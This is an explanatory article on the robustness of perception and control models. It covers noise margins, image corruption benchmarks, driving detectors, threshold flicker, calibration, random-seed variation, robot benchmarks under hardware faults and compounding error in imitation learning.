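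They also apply a theorem that holds for every model, whatever the shape of its boundary. If a model mislabels 1 percent of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33 standard deviations of an error. To move errors further than this from typical noisy images, developers must also lower the model's error rate in noise.

Resistance to random noise, however, differs from resistance to worst-case changes, and a test of one can mislead about the other. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures resistance to random noise as the probability that a label stays correct, and worst-case resistance by whether any input within a given distance gets a wrong label. It compares 13 training methods across 229 models. Training on worst-case changes usually improved both kinds of resistance but reduced accuracy on clean images. Methods aimed at random noise preserved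 more of that accuracy but protected less against the worst case.

For accidental sensor noise, the random figure is the one that matters. The worst case matters when someone may be searching for input changes that cause it. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found recent lidar detectors as vulnerable to deliberate changes as older ones.

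### One-pixel shifts

Some ordinary changes to an image disrupt classifiers far more than their size suggests. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six image classifiers on 1,000 pairs of images that differed by a single pixel of position or size. People could not see the difference. When the researchers cropped the images as in training and shifted the crop by one pixel, the top label changed in about 5 to 14 percent of pairs. When they shrank the image, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the top label changed in nearly 30 percent of pairs for one network.

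The researchers acknowledge that the higher figure comes from images unlike those in the training set, so it is weaker evidence about normal use. But even 5 percent is a lot for a change that every moving camera constantly produces.

The cause is subsampling. To save computation, many layers of these networks keep only some positions, such as every second one. Suppose an internal feature responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre. If the next layer keeps only even-numbered positions, the response disappears when the wheel moves from position 100 to 101. By its last layers, one of the networks keeps only one position in 60 along each axis, so its design guarantees an unchanged answer for only one shift in 3,600.

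Better design can largely remove this weakness. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested a small vision transformer, a more recent type of network, under random shifts of a whole number of pixels. The network kept the same label for 83.7 percent of images. A redesign that avoids the subsampling problem raised this to 99.2 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 70 percent. The shifts were not limited to one pixel, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Azulay and Weiss.

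### Damaged images

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, the test that most later work on damaged images uses. It applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, at five levels of severity. A companion test uses short sequences in which the image changes very slightly from frame to frame, and measures how often the top label changes between neighbouring frames. For ResNet-18, a standard network of the time, the label changed in 15.6 percent of steps when the image gradually changed size.

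They also asked whether progress in image recognition had made networks more robust. On their scale, ResNet-50 made 23 percent fewer errors on damaged images than the older AlexNet. But it was also much better on clean images, and its loss of accuracy from the damage was about 5 percent larger than AlexNet's.

Since then, training on far larger image collections has helped. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best ImageNet-C result among the large vision models it compares. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds that models combining images and text are fairly robust to many common kinds of damage, though noise, blur and snow still affect them more.

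Similar models can respond very differently to the same noise. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that one model, ALIGN, fell almost to chance at recognizing people after minimal noise, while two similar models, CLIP and SigLIP, held up. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edits, such as compression and brightness changes, and described the models as generally non-robust. They mainly measured how far a model's internal description of an image moved. That description can move a long way without changing the label, but accuracy did fall in some applications.

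### Measurements for driving

Driving systems have to identify objects and locate them in three dimensions. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on the nuScenes driving dataset in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*. They applied 27 kinds of artificial damage and averaged the results over five severity levels. The scores below are mean average precision out of 100, which rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises false alarms. BEVFormer uses cameras, CenterPoint uses lidar, and the team's own RoboDistill uses both.

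| Condition | BEVFormer | CenterPoint | RoboDistill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.65 | 59.28 | 70.52 |
| Gaussian noise in the camera | 15.04 | not applicable | 67.90 |
| Gaussian noise in the lidar | not applicable | 45.79 | 59.90 |
| Snow | 5.73 | 55.90 | 69.00 |
| Lidar with a reduced field of view | not applicable | 20.84 | 47.34 |

Camera noise lowered BEVFormer's score by almost two thirds and RoboDistill's by less than 4 percent. RoboDistill's second sensor explains only part of the difference, because the score of a camera-only version fell only from 53.27 to 49.98.

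However, this comparison favors the new model, because Song and colleagues pretrained its image component on driving images with the same kinds of damage that the test uses. Hendrycks and Dietterich had discouraged this practice because it overstates robustness to new faults. On a second dataset, KITTI, the score for detecting cars in rain was 86.81 with the pretraining and 56.76 without it. The experiment does not separate the benefit of seeing more driving images from the benefit of seeing the test's faults in advance. RoboDistill shows that engineers can train away much of the harm from faults they anticipate, but it provides less evidence about unanticipated faults.

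Combining sensors also makes a system depend on their timing. When Song and colleagues put the camera and lidar data out of step, RoboDistill's score fell to 59.87 and that of the team's previous model fell from 69.91 to 40.93. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that delaying the lidar by a single frame cut the detection score by up to 88.5 percent. *AsyncBEV* (2026) also finds a large drop in performance in two other detectors at an offset of half a second. A second sensor does not automatically compensate for a faulty one. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that standard methods of combining camera and lidar data deteriorate substantially when the data from either sensor is missing, corrupted or noisy.

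In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) retrained every model from scratch on clean data, then tested it on eight kinds of lidar damage, so no model had trained on the damage used to test it. The models had to label each point as car, road, pedestrian and so on. The scores measure overlap with the correct labels, again out of 100.

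MinkowskiNet, the oldest of the seven models tested on nuScenes, fell from 73.5 on clean data to 26.6 with crosstalk, but motion blur barely affected it (73.4). The newer HARP-NeXt fell from 77.1 to only 67.3 with crosstalk, but to 34.9 with motion blur. An engineer who chose between the two after testing only one of these faults would pick the model that does worse under the other.

Whether the newer models are better overall depends on how the scores are averaged. Abou Haidar and colleagues divide each model's error for each of eight kinds of damage by MinkowskiNet's error, then average the ratios. On this measure, where lower is better, MinkowskiNet scores 100 by definition and the best of the six newer models scores 103.7. But a plain average of the eight scores, where higher is better, puts HARP-NeXt ahead of MinkowskiNet, at 59.9 to 56.4. Motion blur raises HARP-NeXt's average ratio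 a lot because MinkowskiNet makes so few errors there.

### How a threshold turns a small change into an action

Suppose a detector keeps boxes with a score of at least 0.50. A pedestrian whose box scores 0.51 in one frame and 0.49 in the next disappears from the output, although the score changed by only 0.02. Planning software that receives only the list of boxes cannot distinguish this from an empty road.

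*Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, calls this "detector flicker" and explains how tracking can prolong it. A tracker may delete an object after one missed frame and then require several new detections before reporting it again. If it requires three, one missed frame removes the object from the output for three frames. At ten frames a second, the car, moving at 72 km/h, travels 6 metres in that time.

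Flicker is common in systems that label every pixel. In drone footage, *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that between 16 and 29 percent of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next, depending on the method. When the researchers corrected one method's results for the drone's movement, which can itself change pixel labels, the average across five scenes fell only from 30 to 26 percent. In *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe similar flicker in the maps of occupied space that driving software builds from camera images, and warn that it harms decisions.

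Lowering the threshold recovers missed objects but also lets through more false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this trade-off with a frozen detector, YOLOv8x. At a threshold chosen so that it missed at most 20 percent of objects on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Lowering the threshold restored the 20 percent limit at night but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. In fog, snow, rain and sand, on a different set of images, separate thresholds met the same limit with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

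No threshold avoids both kinds of error, so someone has to decide how many false alarms a missed object is worth. Taylor and colleagues call this number λ. If a box has probability p of being a real object, discarding it carries an expected cost of λp, and keeping it an expected cost of 1 − p. Keeping it is the better choice when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

If one missed pedestrian is as bad as nine false alarms, the software should keep every box that has at least a 10 percent probability of containing a pedestrian. This rule depends on accurate probabilities, and a detector's raw score is often not a reliable probability.

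### Why the confidence score may give no warning

A low confidence score can flag a doubtful label to the rest of the system, but a missed object has no box and therefore no score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors provide no explicit measure of uncertainty for the areas outside their boxes, although planning a car's route requires knowing how likely those areas are to be clear. Taylor and colleagues likewise note that nothing reveals a miss while the system is running.

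The scores of the remaining boxes can also mislead. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) describes overconfidence as a known fault of neural-network detectors. One measure of it is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and how often it is right. If a detector reports 90 percent confidence for a group of boxes and only half are correct, the gap for that group is 0.4.

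*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured calibration error for several detectors. The error for DETR, a transformer-based detector, was 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night, so its confidence was a poor guide even in clear weather. Detectors of the YOLO family kept a low calibration error in every kind of weather tested. However, they can still miss more objects at night, as Taylor and colleagues found with YOLOv8x, and good calibration of the reported boxes does not reveal those misses.

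### Most small noise changes nothing

Perception is usually less fragile than this may suggest, because most inputs lie far from a decision boundary and the flip probability falls extremely fast with distance. At m = 6 and s = 1, it is about one in a billion, or one flip in three years at ten frames a second. Fawzi and colleagues show that random noise can be harmless even for an image close to a boundary, because so little of the noise points toward the boundary.

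Experiments support this for mild changes. *CNS-Bench* (2025) altered images by gradually increasing amounts and found that 11 modern classifiers lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy at the lower settings. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise did not visibly lower CLIP's accuracy until the third of five severity levels, and shot noise did not until the fourth.

Average accuracy can hide flips, however, because some correct labels become wrong while some wrong ones become correct. An average also doesn't show which inputs are at risk. Suppose 99 percent of inputs have m = 6 and 1 percent have m = 1, with s = 1 for all inputs. The overall flip rate is 0.16 percent, close to the 0.135 percent in the earlier example, where every input had m = 3. But here nearly all the flips occur among the inputs with m = 1, each of which has a 16 percent chance of flipping in any frame.

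In driving, those inputs tend to be objects that are distant, small or partly hidden. An approaching pedestrian is at first too small to detect and later fills much of the image, so the score must cross the threshold at some point. Near the threshold, a little noise is enough to make the detection appear and disappear. How much this matters depends on the pedestrian's distance and the car's speed.

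## Why does behaviour become less predictable as conditions get worse?

Bad conditions can make a system's output less predictable from one moment to the next, even before errors start to compound. Noise grows while margins shrink, inputs stop resembling the training data, and a single cause such as fog degrades several components at once. These changes usually cause more errors but not always more variation, because a system that fails every time is predictable.

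### Stronger noise and narrower margins

An input at distance m from the decision boundary, with noise of standard deviation s, has a flip rate of Φ(−m/s), which depends only on the ratio m/s. The table starts with the earlier example, where m = 3 and s = 1, and then shows worse conditions.

| Noise s | Distance m | Flip rate | Average time between flips at ten frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
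| 1 | 3 | 0.135% | 74 seconds |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.4 seconds |
| 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.5 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 15.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 0.6 seconds |

Tripling the noise makes flips about 118 times as frequent. Doubling it while the distance falls from 3 to 2 has the same effect, since m/s is 1 in both cases. The second case is more realistic because at dusk a camera image becomes noisier relative to its brightness, and a pedestrian's dark coat also stands out less from the road.

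Doubling the noise alone adds 6.5 percentage points to the flip rate, and shortening the distance alone adds 2.1. Making both changes together adds 15.7 points, almost twice the sum, so testing one change at a time would miss much of the combined effect.

As noise increases, the flip rate also grows by a larger factor for inputs that looked safest beforehand. At m = 6, doubling the noise raises the rate from one in a billion to 0.135 percent, more than a millionfold. At m = 1, the same doubling raises it from 15.9 to 30.9 percent, and with two labels it can never pass 50 percent at any noise level. A test of a million frames would usually show no flips at either m = 5 or m = 6, but if the noise doubles, the rate rises to 0.62 percent at m = 5 and 0.135 percent at m = 6.

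### More errors or more variation?

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p. Two independent runs then end differently with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.98, about 4 percent of pairs disagree. At p = 0.5, half of them do. At p = 0.02, the share falls back to about 4 percent, although the system now almost always fails.

Worsening conditions thus increase variation only until the success rate falls to one half. In the noise sweep above, the share of correct labels falls from 99.9 to 84.1 percent, so errors and variation grow together. This assumes the label is correct without noise. If it is wrong, stronger noise increases variation but reduces errors, because some of the flips correct the label.

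Benchmarks add a complication, since they usually report one success rate for many different tasks. A rate of 50 percent could mean that every task succeeds half the time, or that half the tasks always succeed and the other half always fail. In the second case nothing varies between runs. If task i succeeds with probability p(i), and P is the average over all tasks, then:

P(1 − P) = average of p(i)(1 − p(i)) + variance of p(i) between tasks

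Only the first term on the right is run-to-run variation, so P(1 − P), which anyone can calculate from a published success rate, is an upper limit on that variation. The true value may be anywhere from zero to that limit, and finding it requires repeating the same task under the same conditions.

### What training leaves undecided

Many sets of weights fit the training examples about equally well. They can give similar answers on inputs close to those examples but different answers on inputs far from them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

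A simple epidemic model with only two unknown numbers illustrates the problem. Each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data determine this difference but not β or D separately. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 equally well. At the peak, 30 percent of the population is infected under the first pair and 1.5 percent under the second. The program's forecast depends on the values from which it happened to start fitting.

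A neural network has millions of numbers that are set by training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

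The lower average means more errors, and the larger standard deviation means more variation between models. Lower accuracy did not always come with more variation. Reduced contrast lowered average accuracy further, to 9.1 percent, but the standard deviation was only 0.8 points.

The team also counted how often two copies gave the same image different labels. The copies disagreed on 16.0 percent of ImageNet images and 50.9 percent of images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's categories, and the copies disagreed on 24.5 percent of ordinary images from those categories, so the fairer comparison is between 24.5 and 50.9 percent, roughly a doubling. Accuracy on ObjectNet averaged only 25.9 percent, so many disagreements were probably between two wrong labels and would not show up in a count of right and wrong answers.

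A larger classifier, pretrained on many more images, had a lower disagreement rate, but the rate still rose from 9.4 percent on the matching ImageNet categories to 25.3 percent on ObjectNet. Better models seem to reduce the problem without removing it.

Choosing the copy with the best score on ordinary images would not have helped much, because that score was at most weakly related to accuracy on the damaged images. The same difficulty appeared in a system that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Ten versions that differed only in the random start of their final training stage varied more on images from a camera type not in the training data than on the standard test. Two of the versions gave about equally reliable confidence scores for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their scores clearly differed for the new one.

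D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a misleading pattern in the training data. In some photographs of skin lesions, for instance, doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they judged cancerous. Using the ink makes a model more accurate on such data, so every copy tends to learn the same shortcut and fail in the same way when the marks are missing, which adds errors but hardly any variation between copies.

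### Newer evidence on random seeds

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech-recognition model six times from identical starting weights on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings. The version with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

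The seed could affect the results only through the order of the training recordings and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Most of the spread remained after dropout was switched off. Ginjala and colleagues therefore suspect the order of the recordings, though they did not make the processors' arithmetic repeatable and can't rule out that rounding contributed.

With a model four times as large, results from three seeds spanned 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three runs will usually span a narrower range than six, so this does not establish that the larger size reduced the spread. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings weakened the effect of the seed but did not eliminate it. More data alone may not be enough to weaken it, since the spread in the main fairness measure increased when the training set grew from 100 to 460 hours of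 similar recordings.

Choosing a seed because it tested well is also unreliable. Le and Cao measured how closely models' certified robustness on one test set correlated with their certified robustness on another. The correlation was strong for handwritten digits but as low as 31.1 percent for images of frost on Mars.

Language models trained from different random seeds can also converge. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the token probabilities of such models. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged. The larger ones slowly grew alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was more reliable for frequent tokens than for rare ones. This fits the general account, in which models agree where training data are plentiful and differ by chance elsewhere.

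A frozen model's weights don't change, so the practical risk comes when a manufacturer retrains or updates it. The new version can score as well as the old one on the usual test and still behave differently in fog or with a new camera.

### Eleven faults in a robot's hardware

The most detailed recent measurements of worsening conditions come from robots. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It used the 40 simulated tasks of the existing LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and changed only the robot's hardware or setup. It applied eleven kinds of fault at five levels of severity, and each model made 500 attempts for each combination of task group, fault and level.

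The pooled results cover the eight models that could attempt all four groups of tasks. The last column gives the ceiling P(1 − P) from above.

| Severity | Success rate | 95% interval | Ceiling on run-to-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.932 | 0.913 to 0.948 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.914 | 0.897 to 0.929 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.822 to 0.865 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.767 | 0.742 to 0.789 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.591 | 0.563 to 0.617 | 0.24 |
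| 5 | 0.509 | 0.481 to 0.536 | 0.25 |

The falling success rate clearly shows that errors increased. Only the mildest level stayed within 5 percent of normal performance. The rising upper limit on variation allows up to four times as much, but it doesn't show that this variation occurred, because each model attempted each starting position only once under each condition.

The wide intervals suggest that part of the spread comes from differences between tasks. At level 3, treating every attempt as independent would give an interval of 0.765 to 0.769. The correct interval is about twelve times wider because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

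Averages over all faults also hide large differences. These are the results at level 3:

| Fault | Size at level 3 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera in a new position | 20° around the workspace, 1.2 times nearer or farther | 0.448 |
| Scene camera turned | 10° | 0.596 |
| Robot base out of place | 5 cm and 10° | 0.692 |
| Wrong direction of movement | 10° | 0.752 |
| Different camera lens | 8° wider or narrower | 0.777 |
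| Different control rate | 50 commands a second instead of 20 | 0.786 |
| Table too high or too low | 4 cm | 0.846 |
| Worn or oversized gripper pads | 15% | 0.846 |
| Wrist camera out of place | 4° and 10 mm | 0.890 |
| Commands too strong or too weak | 20% | 0.908 |
| Noise in the reported arm pose | 10 mm and 2° | 0.931 |

The ranking depends partly on the chosen sizes, because 10 degrees of camera rotation and 5 centimetres of base movement can't be compared on a common scale. Cui and colleagues do not claim that their levels match the drift of real robots. The levels for control rate are also not in order of difficulty. Success drops to 0.153 at level 4, where the rate is 5 commands a second, and this accounts for part of the steep fall between levels 3 and 4.

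Apart from the control rate, the decline was fairly regular. In 222 of the 304 combinations of model, task group and fault, success never rose from one of the five levels to the next. Most of the others fell overall but had a small reversal. For example, one model's success under camera movement rose from 0.438 at level 4 to 0.480 at level 5.

Training on one kind of disturbance barely helped with the others. Two of the nine models share a design, but only one had extra training on changed scenes and camera views. That model did better when the scene camera moved (0.787 against 0.590, averaged over all levels), but the two differed by at most 0.02 on faults the extra training didn't cover.

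A model called NORA does not use the wrist camera, so the fault that moves this camera served as an accidental control and should have changed nothing. Yet 30 of NORA's 2,000 outcomes (1.5 percent) differed from those without the fault. Because 17 were new successes and 13 were new failures, the success rate moved by only 0.2 percentage points. Cui and colleagues did not isolate the cause and mention numerical nondeterminism as one possibility. However, all five levels of the fault gave identical outcomes, which points instead to some consistent difference in how the program ran the faulty and fault-free conditions.

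### Why pose noise was harmless in one benchmark and severe in another

The pose of a robot's hand is its position and orientation. Noise in the reported pose had almost no effect in these tests, where the success rate was 0.931 with noise and 0.932 without it. This is because the noise reached only the learned model, while the controller, the software that drives the joints, still used the true values. Most of the models also rely on the camera images to locate the arm, and three of the nine do not take the pose as an input. But X-VLA specifies absolute positions for the hand, so it needs an accurate current position, and its success rate fell from 0.976 to 0.777 at the highest noise level.

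The team checked this explanation by adding the same noise to the controller's own estimate. They tested one model, OpenVLA-OFT, on one group of tasks.

| Position noise | Success with noise only in the report | Success with noise in the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| 5 mm | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 10 mm | 0.972 | 0.890 |
| 20 mm | 0.960 | 0.470 |

At 20 millimetres of noise, the success rate was either 0.960 or 0.470, depending on where the noise was added. A faulty joint sensor in a real robot would affect both the report and the controller, so the 0.960 result understates the danger of such a fault. The lower rate is again evidence of more failures but not of more variation, because with only one attempt per starting position, a 50% chance of success at every position looks the same as certain failure at half of them and certain success at the rest.

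In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same 40 tasks under 22 kinds of disturbance. Under pose noise, the models kept on average 39.1 percent of their normal success. Only blocking part of the camera image was more damaging, at 32.7 percent.

The amount of position noise doesn't explain the disagreement. Both teams added up to 5 centimetres, and at that level the model π0.5 succeeded in 96.8 percent of attempts in the first benchmark and 31.0 percent in the second. Chen and colleagues added more rotation, up to 15 degrees instead of 8. But in the first benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT kept its normal success rate on one group of tasks even when the reported pose was entirely wrong.

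A better explanation is that the noise in the second benchmark affected more than the models' inputs. In another of its tests, Chen and colleagues replaced all the information about the arm's state with zeros, and the models GR00T and UniVLA still succeeded in 64.5 and 55.0 percent of attempts. Under the strongest pose noise, they succeeded in only 16.5 and 11.0 percent. If a model can work without this information, noise in it alone should not do so much harm. The list of settings also assigns pose noise to the robot's "state" and the missing information to the "sensor". The noise may therefore have disturbed the arm's actual motion, as in the controller experiment, although the paper describes it as a change to the models' inputs.

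This does not explain why OpenVLA-OFT fell to 6.5 percent when its state information was all zeros, even though random or frozen state information had not harmed it in the first benchmark. Zeros may resemble its training data less than random poses do, or the two teams may have connected the model differently.

Something other than the faults may also have caused part of the loss in the second benchmark. Even light image compression lowered π0.5's success rate from 97.0 to 74.5 percent. The rate was 75.5 percent with one extra object on the table and 93.0 percent with five. It is hard to see why more clutter would help, so something common to the disturbed runs may have lowered their scores. Comparing severity levels with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the undisturbed runs. Pose noise still looks serious by that measure, since π0.5's success rate fell from 68.5 percent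 at the mildest level to 48.0 and then 31.0 percent as the noise increased.

### Several faults at once

Both benchmarks introduce one fault at a time, but in real conditions faults often occur together. Fog scatters the light that reaches a camera and weakens a lidar's echoes. Vibration blurs images and can shift several sensors out of alignment.

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian in 0.135 percent of frames in clear air and 15.9 percent in fog, the first and last rates from the noise sweep. If fog is present 5 percent of the time, each sensor misses in 0.92 percent of frames overall. An engineer who treats the sensors as independent would square that figure and expect both to miss in one frame out of 11,800. But both miss in 2.5 percent of foggy frames, so the overall rate is about one in 790, or 15 times the estimate, even though the sensors still err independently within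 the fog. If fog also hid the same pedestrians from both sensors, the rate would be higher still.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier robot benchmark, found that modest changes cut some models' success rates from about 95 percent to below 30. One experiment blacked out camera images entirely. Three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts when only the scene camera was black, but success was close to zero when both were.

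Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of milder disturbances on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts for each pair. If two disturbances act independently, each should remove the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. Without any disturbance the model succeeded in 97.1 percent of attempts. Altered lighting lowered this to 82.1 percent and image noise to 71.5 percent. Both together should then give:

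0.821 × 0.715 / 0.971 = 0.605

The measured rate was 54.0 percent. The shortfall was larger when a changed background was combined with a moved camera. The robot succeeded in 37.7 percent of those attempts, compared with the 50.6 percent expected if the two changes had independent effects. Success rates were below the expected rate for all 15 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them. The test probably overstates the certainty, because it treats all 2,000 attempts as independent, and attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome.

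These pairs show that disturbances can reinforce each other inside one model, which is related to but different from fog affecting two sensors. They also show that errors can increase while the ceiling on run-to-run variance falls. Adding image noise to altered lighting raises that ceiling from 0.15 to 0.25, but adding a moved camera to a changed starting position of the arm lowers it from 0.24 to 0.15 as success drops from 39.1 to 19.1 percent.

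### When failure becomes consistent

Behaviour can become less predictable as conditions worsen, then predictable again once the system fails almost every time. In tests by Cui and colleagues, X-VLA succeeded in 97.8 percent of attempts to pick up objects and put them in a basket. As the scene camera moved further from its usual position, success fell to 37.6, 14.2 and 2.6 percent at the first three levels. The ceiling on run-to-run variance rose from 0.02 to 0.23, then fell to 0.12 and 0.03. Another model, MolmoAct, failed all 500 attempts at level 3. The true variance may be far below a ceiling near 0.25, but a ceiling near zero means the outcome hardly varied, as was the case for both models at this level.

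Sometimes a model goes from usually succeeding to almost always failing, with no variable range in between. When Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate dropped from 92.5 to 0.5 percent, and further clauses made no real difference. Under motion blur, π0.5's success rate fell more gradually, from 65.0 to 34.5 to 0.5 percent over three levels of blur, while TBD-VLA stayed at about 65 percent throughout. More stress does not necessarily make behaviour less stable, and researchers at Princeton found no systematic relation between robustness and task difficulty.

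An arm that fails every time can still behave differently each time, missing a cup on the left in one run and on the right in the next. But failures can also be consistent. When Fei and colleagues changed instructions to name a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero. In nearly all the runs they examined, the robot carried out the original task, for example putting the alphabet soup in the basket when told to fetch the butter.

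Safety systems that look for disagreement between repeated runs could miss severe failure. If X-VLA's success rate were the same for every starting position, two runs would disagree up to 47 percent of the time at the first level of camera movement, which would be an obvious warning. At the third level, the robot failed almost every attempt, but two runs would disagree only 5 percent of the time, about as often as with the camera in its normal position.

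## When do small errors grow over time, and when do they die out?

If a detector misreads one video frame, the mistake has no effect on the next image, which arrives a tenth of a second later. A robot arm that moves a millimetre too far, however, starts its next movement from the wrong place. Engineers call this feedback, because the action changes the next input. The next action may correct the error or enlarge it, and an error that grows in this way is called a compounding error.

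### One millimetre per step

Let e(t) be the arm's distance from its intended path at step t. Each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a new error d:

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + d

Suppose the arm starts exactly on its path and d is 1 mm.

| a | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | Settles at 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | Grows steadily |
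| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1.16 m | Grows exponentially |

At a = 0.9, the arm loses a tenth of its existing error at each step and gains a new millimetre, so the error levels off at 10 mm, where the loss equals the gain. At a = 1, the error grows by a millimetre per step. At a = 1.1, each step also enlarges the existing error by a tenth. A ten-step test would reveal little of this, because the three errors would still be within a centimetre of each other.

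A constant d sends every run off course in the same way, so the error is bias. If d is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 mm, the runs scatter around the path instead. After 50 steps, the standard deviation of the arm's position is 2.3 mm at a = 0.9, 7.1 mm at a = 1 and 256 mm at a = 1.1. These figures are smaller than those for a constant d because random errors partly cancel, but whether the errors stay bounded depends on a in the same way.

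### Delay and poor grip

Suppose a controller removes 80 percent of the error it measures at each step, so that a = 0.2. If its measurements are two steps old, it keeps correcting errors that it has already removed, and overshoots:

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.8 · e(t−2) + d

The error now swings from side to side, and the swings grow by about 8 percent per step. With a delay of one step, they would shrink by about 11 percent per step. A gentler controller that removes 30 percent of the measured error stays stable even with the two-step delay. A computer that slows down under heavy load can therefore destabilize a controller that worked well in testing, and the risk is greatest for controllers that try to remove the largest share of the error at once.

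Poor grip weakens the steering correction. Suppose a vehicle's sideways error would grow by 20 percent per step if nobody steered, as it might at the start of a skid, and that steering on a dry road reduces this growth by 30 percentage points. Then a = 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. With two thirds of the grip, steering removes only 20 points and a = 1. With one third, it removes 10 points and a = 1.1. A 1-centimetre error then grows to over a metre in 50 steps, even though the sensor noise hasn't changed, unless a fallback controller or an obstacle stops it first.

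The effect of noise also depends on where it enters the loop. In robot tests by Cui and colleagues, 20 mm of noise did far more harm inside the arm's controller than in the position reported to the model.

### Learning from an expert's recordings

Many robot controllers come from imitation learning. An expert performs a task, a computer records what the expert saw and did, and engineers train a model to produce the same actions. But a good expert rarely strays, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery. A model that drifts off the expert's path has to act in situations that its training barely covered.

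In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the classic bound on how many wrong actions such errors can cause. Suppose the model picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and the task has T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake makes every later action wrong too. To estimate the total, we multiply ε by the number of steps left and add this up over every step where the first mistake might occur. This gives about εT²/2 wrong actions, within their bound of εT². With ε = 0.001, the model takes about 5 wrong actions on average in 100 steps and 20 in 200, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of wrong actions. A model that recovered at once would average only 0.1 and 0.2.

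This argument applies only when actions are either right or wrong, like moves in chess. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that it fails for steering angles and motor forces. A learned controller almost never matches the expert's number exactly, so every action would count as a mistake and the bound would be uninformative.

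### Exponential growth in a stable system

The proven result for continuous actions is much worse. For some systems, disturbances die out exponentially both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it, yet the learned controller's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Suppose, for example, that a system has a = 0.9 when left alone, and that the expert stays within 0.1 mm of the path in every recording. A learned controller wrongly pushes the system away from the path by 20 percent of the current error. On the recordings, this mistake is at most 0.02 mm, so the controller looks very accurate. But in use, the push raises a from 0.9 to 1.1.

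In the proof, the learner can't determine from the recordings which of two possible systems it faces. The reaction that stabilizes one system destabilizes the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The learner has only the expert's recordings. It can't practise, ask for corrections or look up how the system responds to its actions.
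- The learned controller is smooth, and its action depends only on the current state. Any randomness it adds is the same in every state.
- The recordings cover a narrow range of states. If they are spread widely enough, ordinary imitation has only limited compounding error.

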